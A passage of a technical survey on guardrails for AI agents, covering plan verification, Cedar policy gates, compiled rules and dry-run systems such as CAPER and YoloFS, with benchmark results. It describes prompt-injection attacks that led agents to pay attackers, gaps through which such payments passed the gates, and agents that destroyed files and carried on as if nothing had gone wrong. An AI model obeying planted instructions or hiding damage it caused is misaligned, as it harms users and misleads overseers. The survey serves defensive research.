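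Some tasks fail because they cannot be planned in advance. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, CaMeL's planning model cannot write the steps because it is not allowed to read the email. Other systems let the model read it, but treat everything the model does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues calculate that a list of ten consequential tasks would then require ten approvals. Their agent can instead ask the user to vouch for the email once. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for the system it builds on.

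Overcautious labels cause other failures. By default, the output of a model call inherits the labels of everything the model read, even text that didn't influence the output. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and reduces it by estimating which inputs affected each call. In a small test, a policy using these labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. But the estimates can be wrong, so this method loses some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

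Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a response to everything that might appear. The average plan grew from 52 to 213 lines and from about 4 branches to 40. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A fixed plan does not protect the data it processes, so false information on the screen can still send the program down the wrong branch.

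### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the agent is about to make a tool call, so the agent may do most of a long task before the gate blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before execution starts. They translate the plan into a finite-state machine, and a program called a model checker searches all of the machine's paths for a violation. In the example of Bob's address, the model checker finds the path on which an untrusted address reaches the messaging tool and returns that path to the planning model as feedback.

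This check could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. Because loops in the model can repeat any number of times, the check also blocks some safe plans.

Checking a whole plan can enforce some liveness rules, which Schneider showed cannot be enforced by a monitor that only watches a run. For example, one of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules for a security team requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The model checker can confirm that every path through the plan contains such a step, but it cannot guarantee that the run will reach that step or that the step will succeed.

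### Soteria and the cancellation plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a check of the plan with a check of each call. Their system uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before a tool runs and what will be true afterwards. A policy specification restricts the sequence of calls. One airline rule, for example, forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it:

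∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every cancellation c must follow a check c′ that concerned the same reservation and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

The agent writes its plan as a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition can make one tool call, and a condition called a guard determines when the agent may take it. He and colleagues give this plan for cancelling a reservation:

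| State | Action or guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | 24 hours or less | Cancel |
| Decide | More than 24 hours | Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan looks sensible, and it respects the airline's 24-hour limit, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

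The verifier infers what must be true at each state from the guards and the contracts of the tools called so far. It then checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path satisfies the policy. This plan can't get stuck because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

For the policy check, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path. The formula requires a flown-flight check before every cancellation, so it is false on the path to "Done", where the log contains a cancellation but no such check. Dafny, the proof tool that He and colleagues use, reports the error, and the system rejects the plan before any tool runs. The model receives the rule the plan violated and tries again, up to eight times. A correct plan would check for flown flights after the lookup and cancel only if there were none.

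This method also restricts the language by forbidding cycles in plans. Its proofs hold only if the contracts describe the tools correctly.

A run can still violate the specifications after its plan is verified, because the model can depart from the plan. The system also proceeds with the best partly verified plan if none passes every check. It therefore adds a monitor that tests every call against the specifications just before execution. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to help find another way forward.

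### The 100% figure

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 43 involving files, documents and terminals. With Soteria, every run conformed to the specifications, while no competing method exceeded 93%. Soteria also led to more tasks being completed without a violation. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% with the best competing methods.

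The 100% conformance figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because He and colleagues measured conformance against the same specifications that the monitor enforces. A monitor that works properly blocks every call that would break a rule, so its runs will always conform. The result shows that the monitor worked, but not that the rules captured what the airline wanted. The rules were also not fixed in advance, since they corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results.

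Some of the published rules are flawed. The airline owes 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay double for every delay and still conform. Another rule, meant to protect documents, blocks any terminal command that contains both "rm", the name of the delete command, and a file extension such as ".csv". It would block the harmless command `python format.py sales.csv` because "format" contains "rm".

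An experiment that added the components one at a time shows where the conformance came from. It used the airline tasks and two of the models:

| Components | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| With plan verification | 10 | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 0 |

Plan verification removed three violations for each model, and the monitor's check at each call removed the rest. He et al. did not test the monitor with unverified plans, so their experiment doesn't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

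Verification might still help agents finish their tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Verification raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of successful, compliant tasks from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Reusable sub-plans, which the system verifies in advance, raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without verified plans, averaged 48.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

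Soteria's strictness lowered the completion rate on the file and terminal tasks. Opus completed 30.2% of them without any guardrail, though most of those runs broke a rule. It completed 18.6% with Soteria.

### The four refund cases

Suppose the agent now submits its refund as a short plan that looks up an order and then pays. The shop requires the amount to come from the order's record and not exceed the price.

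1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** A type check refuses the plan before the lookup runs, because the refund tool's contract requires a number.
2. **480 euros.** The verifier refuses the plan, because the agent typed the amount in and did not take it from the record. A rule about origin alone would not be enough, since ten times the recorded price also comes from the record. The limit on the amount covers that case, and it works for products of any price, unlike the fixed maximum in a schema.
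3. **The wrong order.** The verifier admits the plan, which looks up a valid order and refunds that same order correctly. A further rule could require the order number to come from the customer's message. It would stop an agent that had picked the number from the customer's account, but not one that had misread a message mentioning both orders.
4. **The false claim.** The verifier admits the plan. Labels could mark the complaint as untrusted, but a policy that refused refunds on that ground would refuse honest customers as well.

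## Policies written as code

In the Soteria experiments, the check at each call stopped most of the violations. That check is an example of policy as code, which means writing rules about permitted actions so that a program, not a model, decides each case. Unlike a schema, a policy can use the shop's records and the customer's identity. It can also check one call at a time, which a plan proof can't do.

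### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language developed by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action. It names the principal (who is acting), the action and the resource (what the action affects), and it can add conditions. The shop could write these two rules, with amounts in cents:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"refund",
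  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == context.customer &&
  context.amount <= resource.price
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.refunded };
```

The first rule lets the agent refund an order that belongs to the current customer, up to the price of the order. The second forbids refunding an order that the shop has already refunded.

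Suppose customer C77 is logged in and the agent asks to refund 4,800 cents on order A1182. The check then runs as follows:

1. The gateway, the software that receives the call, looks up A1182. The order belongs to C77, cost 4,800 cents and has no earlier refund. The gateway passes these facts to the policy engine, along with the amount from the call and the customer's identity from the login.
2. The engine compares the principal, action and resource with each rule. Both rules match.
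3. It evaluates the conditions of the permit rule. The customer is the same, and 4,800 is not more than 4,800, so the rule applies.
4. It evaluates the condition of the forbid rule. `refunded` is false, so the rule does not apply.
5. It allows the call, because at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

If the agent repeats the call an hour later, `refunded` is true, so the forbid rule applies and the engine refuses. If the agent asks for 48,000 cents, neither rule applies, and the engine refuses because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The order of the rules makes no difference.

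The result of a policy check depends on where its facts come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The model supplies that date as an argument of the call, so a wrong date could get a refund approved for an old order. Another example in the post uses the customer's membership tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter.

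Missing facts are another risk. Yu and colleagues point out that a prohibition does not apply if the fact it needs is missing, so the call goes through, while a precondition blocks the call until the fact is there. The shop would therefore do better to make "not yet refunded" a condition of the permit rule.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between calls. This makes evaluation fast and predictable, but another program has to maintain any running total, such as the amount refunded to a customer today.

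### Gates on cloud platforms

The large cloud companies now offer such gates for agents. AWS made its version generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar policies. It also hides from the model any tool that the policies would always deny. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS connected the product to its content filters in June.

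Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a similar product, is in public preview. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* lists Cedar, the configuration format YAML, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, as ways to write the toolkit's rules. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a portable file that specifies where and when an agent's software must consult the policies, whichever language they are written in.

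Google's equivalent is Agent Gateway. In *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a Google tutorial about a mortgage assistant, the gateway checks the agent's identity against an access policy for each tool. The *Agent Gateway overview* also describes an optional check of tool calls against constraints written in ordinary language. These constraints are not policy as code, because a model has to interpret them.

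Like any gate on declared tools, these gates do not cover a script that reaches the payment system by another route.

### Rules that need judgement

A program can apply a rule only if it can look up or calculate every fact the rule depends on. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such rules state-decidable, because they can be decided from the tool call's arguments and the current records. "No refunds after 90 days" is state-decidable. "Offer a reasonable goodwill payment" and "act in the customer's interest" are not, since two careful employees with the same records could disagree.

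The shop could replace "reasonable" with a limit of 20 euros. A program could then decide every case, but it would refuse a fair payment of 25 euros to a customer whose order had failed twice, and allow an undeserved payment of 15 euros. If the shop keeps the original rule, the gate has to send these calls to an approver.

Some rules that seem checkable from the system's state leave room for interpretation. In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy, the airline's agent must list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program can search the customer's messages for a "yes", but it cannot easily tell whether the agent's list was adequate. It is also unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes.

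Yu and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with an AI judge on 159 calls from the airline and retail tasks, and the two disagreed on 77. Of those disagreements, 43 were about how to read the confirmation rule. In another 30, the judge was wrong about facts in the records. For example, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour limit.

### Four hand-written gates for an airline

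Reddy and colleagues tested how much simple gates help when the tools do not enforce the policy. They used τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the cancellation tool cancels any reservation that exists, even if the policy forbids it. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 78% of its failures were silent.

The four gates are short Python functions. Each reads the proposed call and the database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. If a gate hits an error, it allows the call. The first gate blocks cancellations that break the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already flown. The others block incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read.

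Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds and found almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Refusals can help because a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task, while an agent that gets a refusal can still try something else.

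The repetition makes a lucky result unlikely, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it does not show how well the gates would work on new ones. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

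The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidates, the four above and one for basic-economy tickets. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the refused change. They also measured how the success rate changed when they removed each gate from the set of five:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success without it |
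|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. It made the most refusals, never made a wrong one, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But the rate fell by only 2 points, so the removal test only weakly supports their conclusion. The baggage gate was right in 2 of its 42 refusals. The passenger-count gate was always right, but the agent did better without it, so even an accurate gate may not help.

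The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied about a fact recorded in the database. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also benefited, rising from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues ran this test only once, with five attempts per task.

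The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight of τ²-bench's retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked whether the called tool existed blocked no calls in 200 test cases.

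The shop could therefore build the price check into its refund tool. A separate gate makes sense if the shop cannot change the tool. It also keeps the rules for many tools in one place, where people can review them.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Three systems divide the work between people and models in different ways:

| System | Who writes the rules | What decides each call |
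|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A developer, in a small rule language | A program |
| Progent | A developer, or a model for each task | A program |
| VeriGuard | A model, whose code a proof tool checks | A program, using facts that a model supplies |

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action or logging it. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. Yu and colleagues report that AgentSpec rules written by a model had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% in tests with agents that control a robot or simulated body. The rules were usually right when they flagged something, but missed about 29% of what they should have caught.

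Progent's rules restrict which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Its developers reported that the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to zero with rules written by people, and to 1.0% with rules that a model wrote for each request.

Yu and colleagues, who have a competing system, reran the automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model. Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were on two bill-paying tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without naming the recipient, so a rule based on the request cannot specify whom the agent may pay.

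VeriGuard, from Google, has a model write the policy as Python code. A proof tool checks the code against a formal contract, and the model revises the code until it passes. At each later check, a model translates the agent's data into the policy's arguments. A mistake in this translation could pass the wrong arguments to a correct policy.

### Translating prose into formal rules

If a model writes the rules, it has to translate people's instructions into a formal language without changing their meaning. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck in checking agents, and cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct. If the translation is wrong, a checker can report that a harmful action breaks no rule.

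The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which a model translates descriptions of toy problems into PDDL, a language for automated planning. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model must write both the starting position and the goal, and a program tests whether the result is equivalent to the correct answer.

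GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time. A planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% matched the text description. The best model, Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the task, matched the description 34.2% of the time. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared object types, which common versions of these puzzles use but the version in the prompt did not.

Newer models did much better on an easier task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) evaluated six models from 2025 on 90 goals for testing video games. The models had to translate only the goal, and for half of the goals the right answer was that the given PDDL model could not express them. The six models answered correctly in 92% to 96% of cases.

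Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed formally. This kind of error is the most worrying for a gate. If a shop's policy requires "reasonable" refunds, a model might invent a precise rule when it should report that none exists. Neither study tested company policies, so their figures are not error rates for a gate's rules.

### Defects in rules

Software can find some bad rules before anyone uses them. AWS lets customers describe a policy in ordinary language, which a model translates into Cedar. One program checks that the translated policy refers to real tools and arguments, and another turns the rules into formulas and looks for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never apply. In another, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but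 a second forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers, so the first has no effect.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion covers only orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though the change looks stricter.

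Yu and colleagues' NOMOS compiles a written policy into rules and checks how they would work with the available tools. It has four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to choose the conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, and it does the whole job five times.
3. A program checks each candidate, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
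4. The program merges duplicates and keeps the rules that won a majority vote across the five attempts.

For example, the model turned the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for basic-economy reservations. When the agent runs, the gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores any claim by the agent that the user has approved something.

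The most striking defect came from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their account. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have helped a customer. NOMOS detected the deadlock using its table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and exempted the two lookup tools.

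The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for defects of this kind:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
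| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The final policies had 10 airline rules and five retail rules. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues switched them all off for another set of candidates. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

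These checks do not show whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. Under one telecom policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model translated this into a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. In runs where the agent had succeeded, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

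In another error, the compiled rule also blocks basic-economy passengers from changing cabin, which the airline allows. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules with hand-written ones that had the same mistake, so the comparison could not reveal it.

### Violations with and without NOMOS

Yu and colleagues then tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench and counted violations among the calls that changed the database:

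| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

They measured violations with the separate hand-written rules, so this is better evidence than Soteria's 100% conformance with its own specifications. The two sets of rules can still share mistakes, as the cabin rule shows.

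The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the airline's rate without the gate was only 36.8%, and retail's was 13.6%. With the gate, the rates were 2.6% and 5.3%.

NOMOS uses the strict reading, in which each attempt uses up the customer's confirmation. In one conversation, a customer agreed to a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the retry because the customer had not confirmed a second time. The agent then gave up and transferred the customer to a human.

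With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the improvement was clearer when Yu and colleagues counted only tasks the agent completed on several attempts. In retail, the agent made about as many changes with or without the gate, and its success rate did not change significantly.

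The retail result seems to conflict with Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates added little in that domain. Retail tools check facts such as an order's status, but most of NOMOS's refusals there were for missing confirmations, which the tools do not check. A tool may enforce some of a company's rules and leave others to the agent.

More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiled rules did not cover. One limits where a refund can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. When a compiler misses a clause, the gate does not enforce it, and nobody gets an error message.

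### Payments that the policy allowed

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for its banking tasks and compiled it into three rules for a pre-execution gate. The most important rule lets the agent pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. Planted instructions succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. The agent still attempted a call that would have helped the attacker in 122 runs, but the gate blocked every such call.

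In 8 of the 288 runs, however, the planted instructions led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. The gate let these payments through because the policy allowed payments to known recipients. They totaled $710. The same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Those payments totaled $41,250, of which $40,000 came from a task in which the user had only asked a question.

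The gate applied its rule correctly each time. To stop these payments, the policy would have to require that the user had asked for each specific payment. Yu and colleagues have not tested such a rule.

The recipient rule also blocks some legitimate payments, such as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill. On the banking tasks, completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a similar policy reduced completion from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to follow a link or contact a person it has found in a message, and the rule treats both the same as obeying an attacker.

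### The four refund cases

1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** The gate refuses the call. Cedar cannot compare a word with a price, so the permit rule does not apply.
2. **480 euros.** The gate refuses the call, because the amount is higher than the price in the order record.
3. **The wrong order.** The gate admits the call if the other order cost at least 48 euros and the shop has not refunded it. It would refuse if the order had cost less, but only by luck. A confirmation rule could help here, because the agent would have to tell the customer which order and product it was about to refund. The customer could then point out the mistake.
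4. **The false claim.** The gate admits the call. A lie about a booking time fails because the airline has recorded the real time, but the shop has no record of the kettle's condition. The shop could require a warehouse worker to inspect the returned kettle and record the damage before the agent may pay. The gate could then check that record, but honest customers would have to wait for their money.

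## Dry runs and simulated execution

A dry run computes or tries out an action's effects without making them permanent, so an approver can judge the effects as well as the call. A policy check compares the call with the shop's records but doesn't work out what the call will do. This hardly matters for a refund, because the arguments state the effect, but a shell command may run a script whose contents appear nowhere in the call.

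People use the term for three different things, which get their picture of the effect from different places:

| Kind of dry run | Source of the picture | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preview by the tool | The tool's own code, applied to current records | The preview stops before the later stages of the action |
| Run in a disposable copy | Real execution | The copy differs from the live system, or the program behaves differently next time |
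| Prediction | A language model's expectations | The model misjudges what the action does |

F(a, s) is the effect of action *a* in state *s*. A dry run that starts from state s₀ gives an estimate, F̂(a, s₀). The estimate can be wrong because F̂ differs from F or because the state has changed by the time the action runs. The second problem can happen with all three kinds.

### Previews computed by the tool

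Terraform is a program that sets up cloud servers and databases from a written configuration. Its `terraform plan` command compares the current state of these resources with the configuration and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. If an agent renames a database's entry in the configuration, the plan may show that Terraform would destroy the existing database and create an empty one. A gate can refuse any plan that destroys a database.

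The plan is still incomplete, because some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until Terraform creates the server. The cloud provider may also reject a change that looked fine in the plan, for instance because the account has reached its limit.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers a server-side dry run. The live server checks the request's permissions, fills in default values and validates the result. It doesn't store the result, so the rest of the system never acts on it. A request to run a program that doesn't exist can therefore pass the dry run and fail later, when a machine tries to download the program.

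Databases allow a third kind of preview. A transaction groups several statements so that the database applies all of them or none. An agent can open a transaction, run an update, count the changed rows and roll the transaction back. If the agent meant to change one order and the count is 40,000, the update's condition was wrong. But the rollback covers only what the database includes in the transaction. In MySQL, for example, the command to delete a table takes effect immediately, even inside a transaction, so an agent that tries to preview it this way loses the table.

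A preview can also have side effects. A Terraform configuration can call outside programs during planning, so a gate that lets every preview through unchecked can let those programs run. Most shell commands have no preview.

### CAPER

An alternative is to run the command somewhere its effects can be undone. CAPER, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Shall We Approve?*, does this for coding agents. Their main example is the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the results of earlier builds and then rebuilds the project. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. It could be only the `build` folder in one workspace, but the source code and version history in another. Because the command is identical in both, a gate that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

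CAPER handles each command in five steps:

1. **Snapshot.** It saves the state of the agent's container, a closed environment with its own files and no network access.
2. **Traced run.** It runs the command in the container and records which processes the command starts, which files it touches and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. **Effects report.** A program reduces this record to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
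4. **Approver.** A language model separate from the agent receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. **Commit or rollback.** If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In the second workspace, the report would list the deleted source files, and the approver could compare that list with a request to rebuild the project.

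The report matters because the raw record is long and mostly irrelevant. On one benchmark, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. In one case, an agent ran a project script that was supposed to check software dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers, so the approver blocked it.

An allowed command runs only once, because the trial run is also the real one. This removes the gap between preview and execution for everything inside the container.

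### How much harm CAPER prevented

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a normal development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of these tasks with CAPER, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval and 14.8% with Claude Code's permission classifier, the best of six existing systems.

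In the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that has a hidden harmful effect. For example, a deployment tool might copy the project as requested but also overwrite a source file. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with each of the existing systems. CAPER blocked one of the 102 safe twins (1.0%). Without the effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of them.

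When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. An approver that learns only that a file has changed can't always tell an ordinary edit from one that replaced the whole program with a comment.

The results also depend on the approver. With a weaker model as approver, the effects report cut wrongly blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have made the weaker model more likely to approve any command, harmful or not.

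More context did not always help either. An approver that saw only the command and the effects report did better than the full version of CAPER, with harmful outcomes in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and no blocked twins. This is probably because destroying a protected file is always wrong in the benchmark. In real work, a user may want the agent to delete source files, and the approver needs to see the request to know that.

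With CAPER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval. The extra running time was modest, at about half a second per allowed command plus a median of 3.2 seconds for the approver's decision.

Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, and neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to CAPER. A single trial run also shows only what a program did that time, so a script that deletes old files on the first of the month will look harmless if tested on any other day.

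### Letting the agent undo its own mistakes

YoloFS also lets commands run before anyone approves them, but it shows the effects to the agent and leaves the final decision to the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the study that preceded it, which covered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the files could be recovered, 40% described a permanent loss, either partial or total. In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones, so these figures don't show how often such losses happen in ordinary use.

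YoloFS is a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It stores the agent's changes separately. The agent sees these changes, but the real files don't change until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but it can't commit its own changes.

Undoing an agent's changes can't remove a secret it has read from its context. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads a sensitive location, such as the folder that holds login keys. This applies to any program the command starts, so reading the file through a script doesn't bypass the check.

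Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of these, it saw that a code formatter had deleted two documents, went back to the snapshot and read the script. It accepted the changes in the other three tasks. In one of those, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be normal for a deployment. The user could still reject the changes in all three before they reached the real files.

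Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 102 dangerous tasks. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of them. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. These figures don't appear to account for the user's final review in YoloFS, which might have caught some of the damage. But they suggest that an agent can't reliably judge its own commands, even when it can see what they did.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, users had to respond 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was about the same.

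### Changes between the check and the action

Staged changes may wait hours for review, and other people can change the same files or records in the meantime. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the shop, a clerk might refund the kettle after the agent previews its refund but before the agent issues it, and the customer would get 96 euros.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) hand-labelled 66 AgentDojo tasks that require at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They counted tasks where outdated information could cause an error, not actual errors.

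One of their remedies combines the two calls into a single tool, so the model doesn't have to run between them. On the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The gap grows when a gate waits for a person, as the one built by Yuan and colleagues does for up to five minutes.

For agents that use a web browser, the problem can arise within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a page can change after an agent chooses a button but before it clicks, so the agent clicks in the same place but the click does something else. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

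It is safer to check again at commit time, as *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. The system saves time by running an agent's likely next tool calls early, in private copies. It records the version of every file each call reads. Before using a result, it compares those versions with the current ones and discards the result if any have changed. In an audit of 4,010 of these checks, the system never wrongly accepted a result.

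Terraform similarly won't apply a saved plan if its record of the resources has changed since the plan was made, but it can miss a change that someone made directly in the cloud provider's control panel.

Comparing file versions doesn't catch every conflict. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one project, gives the example of one agent renaming a function while another adds a line that calls it by its old name. The edits are on different lines, so they can be merged, but the program no longer works. Before writing an agent's changes to the real project, Aegis OS adds the other agents' changes to that agent's copy and can test the combined code. If the test fails, it writes nothing to the project.

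The shop can solve its own problem with one database transaction that checks that the order hasn't been refunded yet and, if so, marks it as refunded. If the clerk has already refunded it, the check fails and the tool doesn't pay.

### Messages and payments

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent message or a payment, so CAPER switches off the network during the trial run. A command that tries to send data fails, and the attempt appears in the report. Switching off the network also stops the agent from sending messages the user wants.

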